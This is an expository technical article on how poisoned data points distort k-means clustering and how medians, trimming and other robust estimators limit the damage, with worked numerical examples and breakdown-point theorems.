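# How poisoned data breaks k-means clustering, and how far medians and other robust estimators limit the damage

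## k-means, means and medians, and what an adversary can change

k-means clustering is a method for sorting unlabelled data into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the method returns k centres and assigns every data point to the nearest one. Each centre is the mean, the ordinary average, of the points in its group. Analysts use clustering to segment markets, to classify web pages and, in computer security, to sort malicious programs into families. Security teams often collect those programs with honeypots, machines that their owners leave vulnerable on purpose so that attackers will infect them. An attacker can then send in samples of their own design, as Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, pointed out, and so write part of the data. A data point that an adversary has added or altered in order to change the clustering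 is a poisoned point. A few of them can do a great deal of damage to k-means, and most of the reason lies in the mean.

### The objective and Lloyd's algorithm

Let x₁, …, xₙ be points in d dimensions and m₁, …, mₖ the centres. k-means looks for the centres that minimise the sum of squared Euclidean distances from each point to its nearest centre:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − mⱼ‖²

Finding the best centres exactly is computationally hard, so almost everyone uses Lloyd's algorithm, which starts from k initial centres and alternates between two steps. The labelling step assigns each point to the nearest centre. The estimation step moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

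In this example, k-means splits the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 into two clusters (k = 2), starting from badly placed centres at 1 and 2. The first labelling step assigns only the point 1 to the first centre and the other five points to the second, and the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres is 246. The estimation step moves the second centre to 7.6, which reduces the sum to 89.2. The points 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre, so the next labelling step reassigns them to it, and the sum falls to 41.68. The next estimation step moves the centres to 2 and 11, where the sum is 4. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

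Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances, so Lloyd's algorithm converges, but the solution it reaches may not be the best one. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 10 wide and 2 high, and one centre starts in the middle of each long side. Each centre is already the mean of its two nearest points, so nothing moves, and the sum stays at 100. With the centres in the middle of the short sides, it would be 4. Because the algorithm's output can differ from the best k-means solution, a theorem about how poison affects one may not hold for the other.

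### Squares against absolute values

Within a single cluster, k-means chooses the centre m that minimises the sum of squared distances to the points. For numbers on a line, this sum is Σ(xᵢ − m)², and its slope with respect to m is −2Σ(xᵢ − m). The slope is zero when m is the mean, because the differences above and below m then cancel. Each point contributes to the slope in proportion to its distance from m. With the sum of absolute distances, Σ|xᵢ − m|, each point below m adds 1 to the slope and each point above m subtracts 1, regardless of its distance. The minimum is therefore at the median, where equally many points lie on each side.

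The numbers 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 have mean 7 and median 7. Changing the 10 to 1,010 raises the mean to 207 but leaves the median at 7. Shifting one of n points by a distance D always shifts the mean by D/n, and D can be arbitrarily large. If the 8 is also changed to 1,008, the median is still 7. A third change, from 7 to 1,007, raises the median to 1,007.

Two altered points out of five can still move the median. If the adversary instead sends the 8 and the 10 far to the left of the three remaining genuine numbers, 4, 6 and 7, the median drops to 4. It stays within the range of the genuine data.

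### Medians in several dimensions, and the two kinds of k-medians

The mean generalises directly to several dimensions, but the median can be generalised in different ways, two of which matter here. The coordinatewise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of Euclidean distances to the data. For the three points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), the mean is (2, 2), the geometric median is about (1.27, 1.27), and the coordinatewise median is (0, 0).

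As the textbook chapter *Location Estimators* explains, the mean minimises the sum of squared Euclidean distances to the data points, the geometric median minimises the sum of plain Euclidean distances, and the coordinatewise median minimises the sum of city-block distances, which add up the absolute differences in the coordinates. The coordinatewise median is very quick to compute, but it depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the data can change the answer. The geometric median does not depend on the axes. It has no closed formula, but the minimisation is convex and efficient algorithms exist. The chapter also compares the three on simulated data in 100 dimensions, modelled on stock returns. On Gaussian data, which has no heavy tails, the mean was the most accurate, the geometric median nearly matched it, and the coordinatewise median was the least accurate.

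Replacing the mean with a median in Lloyd's algorithm gives k-medians clustering, a name that covers two methods. *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (Jana, Yang and Kulkarni, 2024) describes both. Euclidean k-medians minimises the sum of unsquared Euclidean distances, and its estimation step computes geometric medians. City-block k-medians uses city-block distance throughout, and its estimation step computes coordinatewise medians. The choice of method affects the labels as well as the centres. For example, with centres at (0, 0) and (3, 2), a point at (0, 5) is nearer to the second centre in Euclidean distance (4.24 against 5) but nearer to the first in city-block distance (5 against 6). Jana and colleagues' own algorithm is a hybrid that uses coordinatewise medians for the centres and Euclidean distance for the labels.

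### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Zuo (2020), in *Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median*, gives the two versions that Donoho and Huber introduced in 1983. In the addition version, the adversary adds m points to n genuine ones, and the fraction is m/(n + m). In the replacement version, the adversary overwrites m of the n points, and the fraction is m/n. A single corrupted point can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown points are 1/(n + 1) and 1/n, which shrink to zero as the data grow. The median of numbers on a line has breakdown points of 1/2 and ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down.

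With five numbers, that comes to three replacements or five additions. Each replacement is more powerful than an addition because it removes a genuine point as well as adding a false one. Some authors, such as Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, instead report the largest fraction of bad points that an estimator can withstand, which for five numbers is 2/5 for the median and zero for the mean.

One half is also the most that any estimator of location can reach if its estimate shifts along with the data. Suppose half the data is a copy of the other half, shifted a million units to the right. No one can tell from the data which half is genuine, so such an estimator must be badly wrong either when the left half is genuine or when the right half is. The coordinatewise and geometric medians also reach one half.

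Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion", and it has two limits that matter for clustering. It counts only unlimited movement, so it ignores the median's drop from 7 to 4. It also assumes we know which points belong to the batch. In clustering, membership depends on the centres, and a poisoned point far enough away can get its own centre and force two real clusters to share another (capture). García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues warn in *Robustness and Outliers* that a single very remote point can do this even to Euclidean k-medians, although each of its centres is a median of its own cluster.

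### What the adversary may do

In a breakdown calculation, the adversary can place a point at any distance, but real attackers usually work under tighter limits. Biggio and colleagues describe attackers of clustering systems by their goal, knowledge and capability, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses similar categories to classify attacks on machine learning in general.

Biggio and colleagues' model of a poisoning attack limits the attacker in two ways. It caps the number of added points, written q here, and it requires every poisoned point to lie in a box, for instance the smallest box that holds all the genuine data. The box makes a large difference because it limits R, the distance of the poison from the cluster it joins. One point that joins a cluster of 100 from a distance of 10 moves the mean by 10/101, or about 0.1, so an attacker confined to the box needs many points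 or well-placed ones. Well-placed points need not be far away. García-Escudero and colleagues describe "bridge points", which lie between clusters and can join them together, and which look unremarkable in each coordinate taken alone.

The same framework divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the data, the features that describe each item, the clustering algorithm, and the algorithm's settings, including how it starts. An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge, the usual worst case. More realistically, an attacker who cannot see the victim's data can gather a similar set from the same source and use it to plan the attack.

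*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) draws the same distinctions, classifying contamination models by whether the adversary sees the genuine sample before acting and whether it can add points, remove them, or both.

| | Commits before the sample exists | Chooses after seeing the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adds points | Huber contamination | Adaptive additive contamination |
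| Adds and removes points | Total variation contamination | Strong contamination |

In Huber's model, a fixed share of the data comes independently from some other distribution. An adaptive adversary instead sees the sample before adding points. According to *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), this is what security researchers commonly mean by data poisoning. Jana and colleagues use this adaptive model for clustering. In the strong model, the adversary inspects the sample and can replace any points, up to a fixed fraction. This adversary can imitate those who only add or only delete points, as *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes.

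Huber contamination differs from random noise because an adversary chooses the fixed distribution that the poisoned points come from. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, stresses this choice and that the adversary may use it to put every poisoned point in the same spot. Simulations often scatter outliers in all directions, so their pulls partly cancel. The pulls of 25 outliers at distance R typically add up to about 5R if their directions are random, but to 25R if they all lie in the same direction. Scattered outliers are therefore a much easier test of a method than outliers placed together.

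An adversary doesn't need to see the data to carry out the crudest attack, because a number like 1,010 ruins the mean of any five small numbers. For subtler attacks, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that seeing the data first gives only a limited advantage in principle, so hiding it adds little robustness. If a procedure withstands an adversary who commits in advance, running it on a random part of a larger sample will withstand the corresponding adversary who looks first. Their guarantee requires the larger sample to grow as the fourth power of the original one, so a procedure that needs 100 points would need 100 million, before counting the other factors in the bound.

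Defending against an adversary who has seen the sample sometimes requires more data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) studies the task of deciding whether a Gaussian distribution has mean zero. Blanc and Valiant cite its result that, for suitable settings, n points suffice when the adversary adds points without seeing the sample, but roughly n^(4/3) are needed when the adversary has seen it, or about 10,000 instead of 1,000. So when the size of the data set is fixed, it matters which adversary a guarantee assumes.

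### Displacement and mislabelling

Two natural measures of the harm are displacement and the mislabelling rate. Displacement is the distance a centre moves because of poisoned points. The mislabelling rate is the share of genuine points that end up in the wrong cluster. Because cluster numbering is arbitrary, the clusters found must first be matched to the real ones.

Some mislabelling happens without any poison. The separation, Δ, is the smallest distance between two true centres, and the noise, σ, is the spread of the points around them in each coordinate. With two Gaussian clusters of equal size and Δ = 4σ, about 2.3 per cent of the points are closer to the wrong centre, even when the centres are known exactly. Jana and colleagues simulated a much harder case, with centres at (−5, 6) and (5, −6) and σ = 10. Assigning each point to the nearest true centre by Euclidean distance mislabelled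 21.8 per cent of the points, so an adversary would be responsible only for mislabelling above that level.

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true labels, so Biggio and colleagues compare the clusterings produced with and without the poison. Looking only at the original points, they count the pairs that one clustering keeps together and the other separates.

Poison can displace a centre without causing any genuine point to be mislabelled, because a label depends only on which centre is nearest. Suppose one cluster fills the interval from −1 to 1 and another the interval from 9 to 11, with centres at 0 and 10. If poison moves the second centre to 14, the boundary between the clusters moves from 5 to 7 and no genuine point changes sides. The displacement is 4, but the mislabelling rate is zero. If poison moves the centre to 20 instead, the boundary reaches 10 and the lower half of the second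 cluster is assigned to the first.

Once outliers are far enough away, moving them farther stops making the labels worse, because the share of mislabelled points cannot exceed 100 per cent. In one of Jana and colleagues' simulations, a group of 40 outliers moved steadily away from four clusters of 100 points each. The mislabelling rate of k-means rose and then levelled off at a high value, which they attributed to the outliers forming their own cluster.

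Cluster assignments can also change greatly while the centres stay within the data. García-Escudero and colleagues imagine fitting three centres to four clear, roughly equally spaced groups. Two groups have to share a centre, and if two different pairs would fit a shared centre almost equally well, adding a few points, or even one, can switch which pair shares. A large part of the data then changes cluster, but the breakdown point does not reflect this because every centre is still among the genuine points. For such cases, the statistician Christian Hennig proposed a measure based on the assignments. It counts a cluster as dissolved if no cluster in the new result has a Jaccard similarity with it above one half, considering only the original points. Jaccard similarity is the number of points two clusters share divided by the number in at least one of them.

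## A worked example: one distant point and two clusters

Suppose 100 genuine points lie at 0 on a line, another 100 lie at 10, and k = 2. On this data k-means puts one centre at 0 and the other at 10, so the sum of squared distances it minimises is zero. An adversary then adds one poisoned point at −R.

Only two ways of dividing these 201 points need comparing. *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* (Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that the best clusters on a line occupy intervals that do not overlap. Points at the same position can also always share a centre. So either the poisoned point joins the cluster at 0 and the real clusters stay apart, or the poisoned point gets a centre to itself and the real clusters share the other, which is capture.

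### How far one point drags a mean

If the poisoned point joins a cluster of s points at 0, the s + 1 coordinates add up to −R, so the mean is −R/(s + 1). The displacement is R/(s + 1), or R/101 in the example. A point at −101 moves the centre to −1, and a point at −500 moves it to −4.95.

For q poisoned points at −R, the displacement is qR/(s + q). Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) show in *Clustering Oligarchies* that, in any number of dimensions, the centre moves a fraction q/(s + q) of the way from the mean of the genuine points to the mean of the poisoned ones. For a given number of poisoned points, only their average position matters, so two poisoned points at equal distances on opposite sides of a cluster's mean leave it where it was.

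### The cheapest solution

Keeping the real clusters apart has a price. The displaced centre is at −R/101, so the poisoned point lies 100R/101 away from it and each of the 100 genuine points lies R/101 away. The cost is

(100R/101)² + 100 × (R/101)² = (100/101)R²

and 99 per cent of it comes from the poisoned point. The cluster at 10 adds nothing.

If the poisoned point captures a centre, the sum of squared distances is the same however far away the point is. The 200 genuine points share a centre at 5, so each contributes 5² = 25, and the poisoned point contributes zero, for a total of 5,000. The two solutions have equal sums when R² = 5,050, which gives R ≈ 71. Beyond that distance, the best k-means solution puts all the genuine points in one cluster and mislabels half of them.

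K-medians minimises the sum of unsquared distances. The median of 100 zeros and one −R is 0, so the total distance is R if the clusters stay apart. If the distant point captures a centre, the two clusters share the other. Each point at 0 can be paired with a point at 10, and a shared centre anywhere between them lies at a total distance of 10 from the pair, so the 100 pairs add up to 1,000. The best k-medians solution therefore keeps the clusters apart until R = 1,000, about 14 times the limit for k-means, and then merges them as k-means does. In *Robustness of classification based on clustering*, Ruwet (2011) concludes more generally that with two clusters, a point sent to infinity becomes a centre even with unsquared distances, and one entire group is misclassified.

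A penalty that grows even more slowly only increases the distance at which the outlying point captures a center. With the square root of distance, the total penalty is √R if the clusters stay apart and 100√10, or about 316, if they merge, so the point captures a center once R exceeds 100,000. As long as the penalty has no upper limit, a point far enough away will outweigh the fixed penalty for merging the two clusters.

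In the solution that keeps the clusters apart, the median keeps the centre at 0 for every R. But the k-medians objective adds up distances over all the clusters, so once R exceeds 1,000, the total is lower when the poisoned point has its own centre than when it stays in a cluster whose median it does not move.

### Ten poisoned points

The adversary now places ten points at −R. If they join the cluster at 0, they move its mean by 10R/110 = R/11, and the sum of squared distances is (1,000/110)R², or about 9.1R². Capture still gives a sum of 5,000, because the ten points coincide and lie exactly on their own centre. The threshold for k-means therefore drops to R² = 550, or R ≈ 23. With unsquared distances the sums are 10R and 1,000, so the threshold for k-medians drops to 100. At R = 50, the best k-means solution gives the poison its own centre, but the best k-medians solution does not.

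For two clusters of s points each, a distance D apart, the same calculation gives these thresholds:

k-means: R = D√((s + q)/(2q))

k-medians: R = sD/q

More genuine data helps both methods, but it helps k-medians far more. With 10,000 points in each cluster and a single poisoned point, the threshold is about 707 for k-means and 100,000 for k-medians. The advantage of k-medians shrinks as the adversary adds points. It disappears at q = s, when there are as many poisoned points as points in a real cluster and both thresholds equal D.

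Poisoned points also capture a centre more easily when they are close together. If five of the ten points are at −R and the other five at 10 + R, a single centre can't be close to both groups, and the threshold for k-means rises from 23 to about 39.

It is debatable whether this is a failure. Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, points out that outliers lying close together and far from everything else may deserve to count as a real cluster, and knows of no formal definition that separates outliers from clusters. Ten identical points at −100 might be a rare type of customer. If real clusters can be that small, a method makes a mistake by not giving them a centre. The data can't determine the minimum cluster size, so the analyst has to choose it. In this example, we know that an adversary planted the ten points, so capture is a failure, but that information isn't available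 to k-means.

An obvious remedy, which García-Escudero and colleagues mention, is to allow a third centre. With k = 3, the poisoned point gets its own centre, the real clusters stay separate, and the sum of squared distances is zero. But an adversary who expects three centres can add a second poisoned point at 10 + R. Three centres must then cover two poisoned points and two real clusters. Either one poisoned point joins the real cluster next to it, which gives a sum of (100/101)R², or the real clusters merge, which gives 5,000. Merging gives the smaller sum once R passes 71, the same threshold as before.

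### Lloyd's algorithm, started from the true centres

All these thresholds describe the best solution, which Lloyd's algorithm may never reach. Suppose the algorithm starts at the true centres, 0 and 10, with one poisoned point at −R. The labelling step assigns the poisoned point to the centre at 0, and the estimation step moves that centre to −R/101. The points at 0 are then R/101 from their own centre and 10 from the other, so they keep their label as long as R is less than 1,010. Up to that distance, the algorithm stops after this one move, with one centre displaced and every genuine point labelled correctly.

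At R = 500, for instance, the algorithm stops with centres at −4.95 and 10 and an objective value of about 247,500, although a solution with a value of 5,000 exists. That solution gets half the labels wrong, so an optimiser good enough to find it would have done more harm.

When R exceeds 1,010, the genuine points at 0 switch to the other cluster. With R = 2,000, for example, the first estimation step moves the centre from 0 to −19.8, and the sum of squared distances falls from 4,000,000 to about 3,960,000. The points at 0 are now closer to the centre at 10, so the next labelling step reassigns all 100 of them, which lowers the sum to about 3,931,000. In the next estimation step, the poisoned point captures the centre it had previously only displaced, the other centre moves to 5, and the sum drops to 5,000. Jana and colleagues expected the same shift from pull to capture in their simulation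 with the receding group of outliers.

Hartigan's algorithm, which *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026) compares with Lloyd's, is a more careful local search. It considers one point at a time and accounts for how the centres would shift if that point changed cluster. In the example, taking one genuine point out of the displaced cluster lowers the sum of squared distances by R²/10,100, and adding it to the cluster at 10 raises the sum by 100 × 100/101, or about 99. The move therefore reduces the sum only when R exceeds 1,000. When R is between 71 and 1,000, no single move improves on the true clusters, so Hartigan's algorithm would stop there as well, even though capture would give a lower sum.

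Between 1,000 and 1,010, Lloyd's algorithm stops at a solution that could be improved by moving one point to the other cluster. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (Li, Metel and Takeda, 2025) shows that this can happen even without an outlier, contrary to a long-standing belief that the algorithm always reaches a local optimum. The paper's example uses the data −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. Started with centres at 0 and 2.5, the algorithm ends with centres at −2 and 2 and a sum of squared distances of 8.5. The point at 0 is equally far from both centres, and moving it to the other cluster would reduce the sum to about 5.2.

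If we replace the mean with the median in the estimation step and start again from 0 and 10, the poisoned point joins the cluster at 0, which then has 101 members. The middle one is a zero, so the centre does not move, no label changes, and the algorithm stops. This happens however large R is. At R = 2,000, the algorithm stops with a total distance of 2,000, although the best k-medians solution, the captured one, has a total of only 1,000. Ten poisoned points don't move the median either, whereas with a mean they cause desertion once R passes 110. The median stays at 0 until the poisoned points match the cluster's own points in number, so it is still at 0 with 99 poisoned points but at −R with 101.

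### Starting on the poison

Starting from the true centres helps the algorithm. Suppose one centre starts on the poisoned point and the other at 10, with R = 20. The points at 0 are 20 away from the first centre and 10 away from the second, so they join the second. With a mean, that centre moves to 5 and the algorithm stops at capture, with a total squared distance of 5,000, compared with 396 for the best solution. With a median, the shared centre settles somewhere between 0 and 10. Every point at 0 is then at most 10 away from it and 20 away from the poison, so the algorithm also stops at capture, with a total distance of 1,000, compared with 20 for the best solution.

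| Procedure | Capture with one poisoned point | Capture with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Best k-means solution | R above 71 | R above 23 |
| Best k-medians solution | R above 1,000 | R above 100 |
| Lloyd's algorithm with means, from the true centres | R above 1,010 | R above 110 |
| Lloyd's algorithm with medians, from the true centres | Never | Never |
| Either version, with one centre starting on the poison | R above 10 | R above 10 |

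The median removes the displacement, but whether it prevents capture depends on where the algorithm starts. If a cluster contains only the poisoned point, its median is that point, so a median update cannot move the centre away.

*Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) describes such traps in general. When clusters are well separated, every non-degenerate local minimum of k-means has either several centres near one true cluster or one centre near the mean of several true clusters. The centre at 5 in the captured solution is an example of the second case.

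If the two starting centres are drawn at random from the 201 data points, they include the poison about 1 per cent of the time. But, as Ackerman and colleagues observe, it is common practice to run Lloyd's algorithm many times from random starts and keep the result with the lowest sum of squared distances. Over 100 runs, the chance that at least one starts on the poison is about 63 per cent. At R = 500, such a run ends with a sum of 5,000, against 247,500 for a run that keeps the clusters apart, so the analyst will keep the result captured by the poison. More runs make this outcome more likely. With medians and unsquared distances, the corresponding sums at R = 500 are 1,000 and 500, so repeated runs protect the real clusters. Past R = 1,000, repeated runs work against k-medians too.

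Ackerman and colleagues prove that well-separated clusters survive repeated random starts if the number of poisoned points is limited and the whole data set, including those points, has a bounded diameter. Without the bound on the diameter, they note, one outlier can radically change the result of every standard method they study.

Real data sets also have both kinds of solution. Dicks and Wales (2023), in *Evolution of K-means solution landscapes with the addition of dataset outliers*, ran k-means from a million random starting positions on two standard data sets, adding up to four remote points to measurements of 150 iris flowers and up to three to measurements of 214 pieces of glass. In some solutions an outlier had its own cluster, and in others it joined a real one. For the iris data with three clusters, the solution with the lowest k-means objective absorbed the outliers into existing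 clusters, and its accuracy hardly fell. For the glass data, whose six classes overlap, accuracy declined as outliers were added. With three outliers, a solution's objective value had no relation to its accuracy, so choosing the run with the lowest value did not help find the right one. These outliers were random and not designed to do damage.

### Spread within the clusters, and more dimensions

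The points in real clusters are spread out. To see what difference that makes, suppose 25 of the first cluster's 100 points move to −3, 25 move to 3, and 50 stay at 0. The second cluster is spread the same way around 10, with points at 7, 10 and 13.

With two clusters on a line, the boundary between them is the midpoint of the two centres. Ruwet and Haesbroeck's *Impact of contamination on training and test error rates in statistical clustering* uses this midpoint to work out error rates. When one poisoned point drags the first mean to −R/101, the boundary moves left from 5. It reaches 3 at R = 404, and from there on Lloyd's algorithm, started from the true centres, assigns the 25 points at 3, or 12.5 per cent of the genuine data, to the wrong cluster. Losing these points makes the first cluster smaller and its mean easier to drag. Once R passes about 579, the points at 0 also switch clusters,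 followed by those at −3, and capture is complete. Without spread, no labels changed until R = 1,010, when all the genuine points in the first cluster switched together.

Spread adds 900 to the cost of both k-means solutions, so the threshold stays at 71 and the best solution is no more fragile than before. For k-medians, the threshold falls from 1,000 to 700. The cost of keeping the clusters apart is now R + 300, because the genuine points are no longer all at their medians. The cost of merging them is still 1,000, because the genuine points' movements to the left and right cancel out when the shared centre lies between the clusters.

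The median of the first cluster stays at exactly 0 in this version only because 50 points are still at 0. In a cluster whose points all differ, poison can shift the median by a limited amount that doesn't depend on R, as in the earlier drop from 7 to 4.

Much of the arithmetic is the same in higher dimensions. If the poison lies at distance R from the first cluster, at right angles to the line between the clusters, the displacement is still R/101 and the thresholds for k-means are still 71 and 1,010. A coordinatewise median, however, can shift slightly in every coordinate at once, and equal shifts in d coordinates move it √d times as far as the same shift in one.

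With enough noise in many dimensions, Lloyd's algorithm may also fail to respond to the data at all. According to *A Batched Hartigan's k-Means Clustering* (2026), when both the dimension and the noise are high, the algorithm can get trapped at essentially every balanced partition, while Hartigan's algorithm provably avoids these traps. The displacement formula suggests why. Every point, genuine or not, pulls its cluster's mean towards itself. With noise σ in each of d coordinates, this makes the squared distance from a point to its own centre about 2dσ²/s smaller than to an equally good centre computed without it. For s = 100, σ = 1 and d = 10,000, the difference is 200. If the true centres are 10 apart, being in the wrong cluster adds only about 100 to the squared distance, so a mislabelled point stays mislabelled even when every other label is right and no data is poisoned.

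## Worst-case theorems: how many bad points each method survives

In the worked example, the damage depended on how far away the poisoned points were. Breakdown theorems are about how many points an adversary needs to break a method when those points can be placed at any distance.

García-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999), in *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means*, studied a family of methods that replace the squared distance with another penalty. K-medoids is a close relative of k-medians in which every centre must be one of the data points. According to García-Escudero and colleagues, k-means and k-medoids have a breakdown point of zero on every data set, meaning that one sufficiently remote point breaks them however many genuine points there are.

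### Why a bounded influence function is not enough

García-Escudero and Gordaliza found this surprising for penalties like the unsquared distance, because a standard measure of robustness gives no warning of it. The influence function measures how fast an estimate changes when a tiny share of contamination appears in one place. Let T(P) be the estimate computed from a distribution P, and let δₓ be a distribution concentrated entirely at the point x. Then

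IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)] / ε, as ε → 0

The influence function of the mean at a point x is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For a distribution with density f and median m, the influence function of the median is 1/(2f(m)) for every x above m and −1/(2f(m)) for every x below, so a point far above the median has no more influence than one just above it.

With a single centre, a penalty with a bounded slope gives a bounded influence function and protects the estimate from remote points. García-Escudero and Gordaliza showed that with several centres the influence function is still bounded, but the penalty no longer protects the estimate from remote points.

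The two-cluster example shows how this can happen. Let a share ε of the data lie at −R and divide the rest equally between 0 and 10. Averaged over all the data, the k-medians penalty is εR if the clusters stay apart and 5(1 − ε) if the poison captures a centre. Capture is therefore cheaper once

R > 5(1 − ε)/ε

The influence function holds R fixed and shrinks ε to zero. The threshold eventually exceeds R, so the clusters stay apart and the median of the cluster at 0 doesn't move. For the breakdown point, ε is fixed and R grows until it crosses the threshold, which is 1,000 with one poisoned point in 201, as before, and about five million with one in a million.

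Some robust versions of model-based clustering, which fits a mixture of probability distributions with one component per cluster, have the same weakness. García-Escudero and colleagues cite Hennig's proof that a single extreme point can break a mixture of t-distributions, whose heavy tails leave room for outliers, or a mixture of normal distributions with an extra uniform component for noise. Both can cope with moderate outliers and fail only under very extreme ones.

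### Penalties that level off

A remote point can always capture a centre if its penalty keeps growing, so an obvious remedy is to stop the growth. Georgogiannis (2016), in *Robust k-means*, analysed a method that can do this. It gives each data point xᵢ a correction oᵢ and minimises

Σᵢ minⱼ min over oᵢ of { ½‖xᵢ − cⱼ − oᵢ‖² + f(‖oᵢ‖) }

where the cⱼ are the centres and f is the price of a correction. A nonzero correction marks the point as an outlier.

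If the penalty on the correction oᵢ is λ times its length, minimising over oᵢ gives Huber's loss, which for a point at distance r from its centre is ½r² up to r = λ and λr − ½λ² beyond that. If the penalty is instead a constant ½λ² for any nonzero correction, the loss is ½r² up to r = λ and stays at ½λ² beyond that.

Georgogiannis proves that when f is convex, as it is for Huber's loss, replacing one point can break a centre in some data sets. The method can detect the remote point as an outlier, but it doesn't reject it, because the point's pull on its centre never falls to zero. In the worked example with λ = 1, that pull moves the centre at 0 by only 0.01, whatever the distance. But the loss still grows with R, and at about R = 900 it exceeds the loss added by merging the real clusters.

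With the flat penalty, a point farther than λ from every centre does not pull on any of them and adds only ½λ² to the total. If one point is replaced, all the centres stay within a bound that depends only on the untouched data. Two replaced points can still move a centre arbitrarily far, because they can lie side by side.

Suppose nine points form two clear clusters, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and at 100, 101 and 102, with k = 2 and λ = 10. An adversary moves 101 and 102 to 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. If the second centre stays at 100, the two moved points each add 50 to the loss. If it follows the moved points, the point at 100 adds 50 and the pair adds almost nothing, so the best solution puts a centre a million units away.

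Georgogiannis's own illustration also has nine points in two clear clusters, and two of the points move far away. In that example, the method treats eight points as genuine, so it must keep at least one of the two that moved.

Georgogiannis also compared robust k-means with trimmed k-means, which discards a fixed share of the data. The simulated data had 500 genuine points from ten non-overlapping Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions, plus 150 outliers drawn uniformly from a box. Georgogiannis set trimmed k-means to discard 30 per cent of the points, more than the outliers' true share of 23 per cent, and tuned λ so that robust k-means marked exactly 150 points as outliers. Over 150 runs from random starting centres, the two methods did almost equally well at grouping the points, locating the centres and finding the outliers.

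Both were erratic, however. In one setting, the accuracy of individual runs ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The paper's text and figure captions also give different sizes for the box, so the severity of the contamination is unclear. A user who doesn't know the number of outliers could not tune λ this way.

### How trimmed k-means works

Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán introduced trimmed k-means in 1997. The analyst chooses a fraction α, and the method discards ⌊αN⌋ of the N points in the data, poisoned ones included. It chooses the discarded points and the centres m₁, …, mₖ together, so as to minimise the usual sum over the points it keeps:

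Σ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − mⱼ‖², over the kept points xᵢ

In one dimension, an ordinary trimmed mean drops an equal share of the points from each end. Data in several dimensions have no such ends, and harmful points may lie between the clusters. Trimmed k-means therefore discards the points whose removal most improves the clustering of the rest. *A Central Limit Theorem for Multivariate Generalized Trimmed k-Means* (García-Escudero, Gordaliza and Matrán, 1999) explains that the region the method keeps is a union of balls of equal radius around the k centres.

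The usual algorithm adds a discarding step to Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Draw k starting centres at random.
2. Find each point's distance to its nearest centre and set aside the ⌊αN⌋ points with the largest distances.
3. Assign each remaining point to its nearest centre, then move each centre to the mean of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving. A point set aside in one round can return in the next.
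5. Run the whole procedure from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest sum.

In the worked example with ten poisoned points at −R, α = 5 per cent allows the method to discard ten of the 210 points. The best solution discards all the poisoned points and puts the centres at exactly 0 and 10, for every R.

An eleventh poisoned point changes this abruptly, because α = 5 per cent still allows only ten discards. One option is to discard ten poisoned points and leave the last one in the cluster at 0. The other is to give all eleven their own centre, merge the real clusters and discard ten genuine points, which slightly reduces the sum. The second option has the smaller sum once R exceeds about 69.

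On unfavourable data, trimmed k-means can keep two planted points even when it could discard both. In the nine-point example, suppose it may discard two points. Discarding the planted pair leaves 0 to 5 in one cluster and 100 in the other, with a sum of squares of 17.5. Discarding 5 and 100 instead leaves 0 to 4 in one cluster and the planted pair in the other, with a sum of squares of 10.5, so the best solution keeps the pair.

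Gallegos and Ritter (2009), in *Trimming algorithms for clustering contaminated grouped data and their robustness*, study a relative of trimmed k-means that also estimates the shape of each cluster. They prove that however many points the method discards, within mild limits, some data set exists on which replacing two points breaks a mean. Replacing one point can't do so, provided that the method resolves ties by discarding the more distant point. Georgogiannis gives the same number, two, for trimmed k-means itself.

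### Well-separated data and the smallest cluster

The figure of two is low for a method that may discard hundreds of points, and it comes from data that do not suit the chosen k. Gallegos and Ritter therefore also calculate the breakdown point for data with k clear clusters. Roughly, they require that any large part of the data fit much worse with k − 1 clusters than with the k natural ones. On such data, moving a centre from a real cluster to a remote group of poisoned points doesn't improve the fit.

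If the smallest cluster also holds more than twice as many points as the method discards, an adversary needs to replace one more point than the method discards to break a mean. As the data set grows, the breakdown point approaches α. It can't be higher, because if the adversary plants one more point than the method can discard, all in a tight remote group, at least one stays in.

The size condition limits α. With k clusters of equal size, the method must discard less than 1/(2k) of the data, which is 25 per cent for two clusters and 5 per cent for ten.

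Similar results hold for TCLUST, an extension of trimmed k-means to clusters of different sizes and shapes. TCLUST gives each cluster a weight pⱼ, a centre mⱼ and a covariance matrix Sⱼ, which describes its spread in every direction. It then maximises

Σ log(pⱼ φ(xᵢ; mⱼ, Sⱼ)), over the kept points xᵢ, each in its cluster j

where φ is the normal density. With no restriction on the shapes, a cluster could shrink around a single point and make this sum infinite. TCLUST prevents this by limiting the ratio between the largest and smallest variances, in any direction and any cluster, to a constant c.

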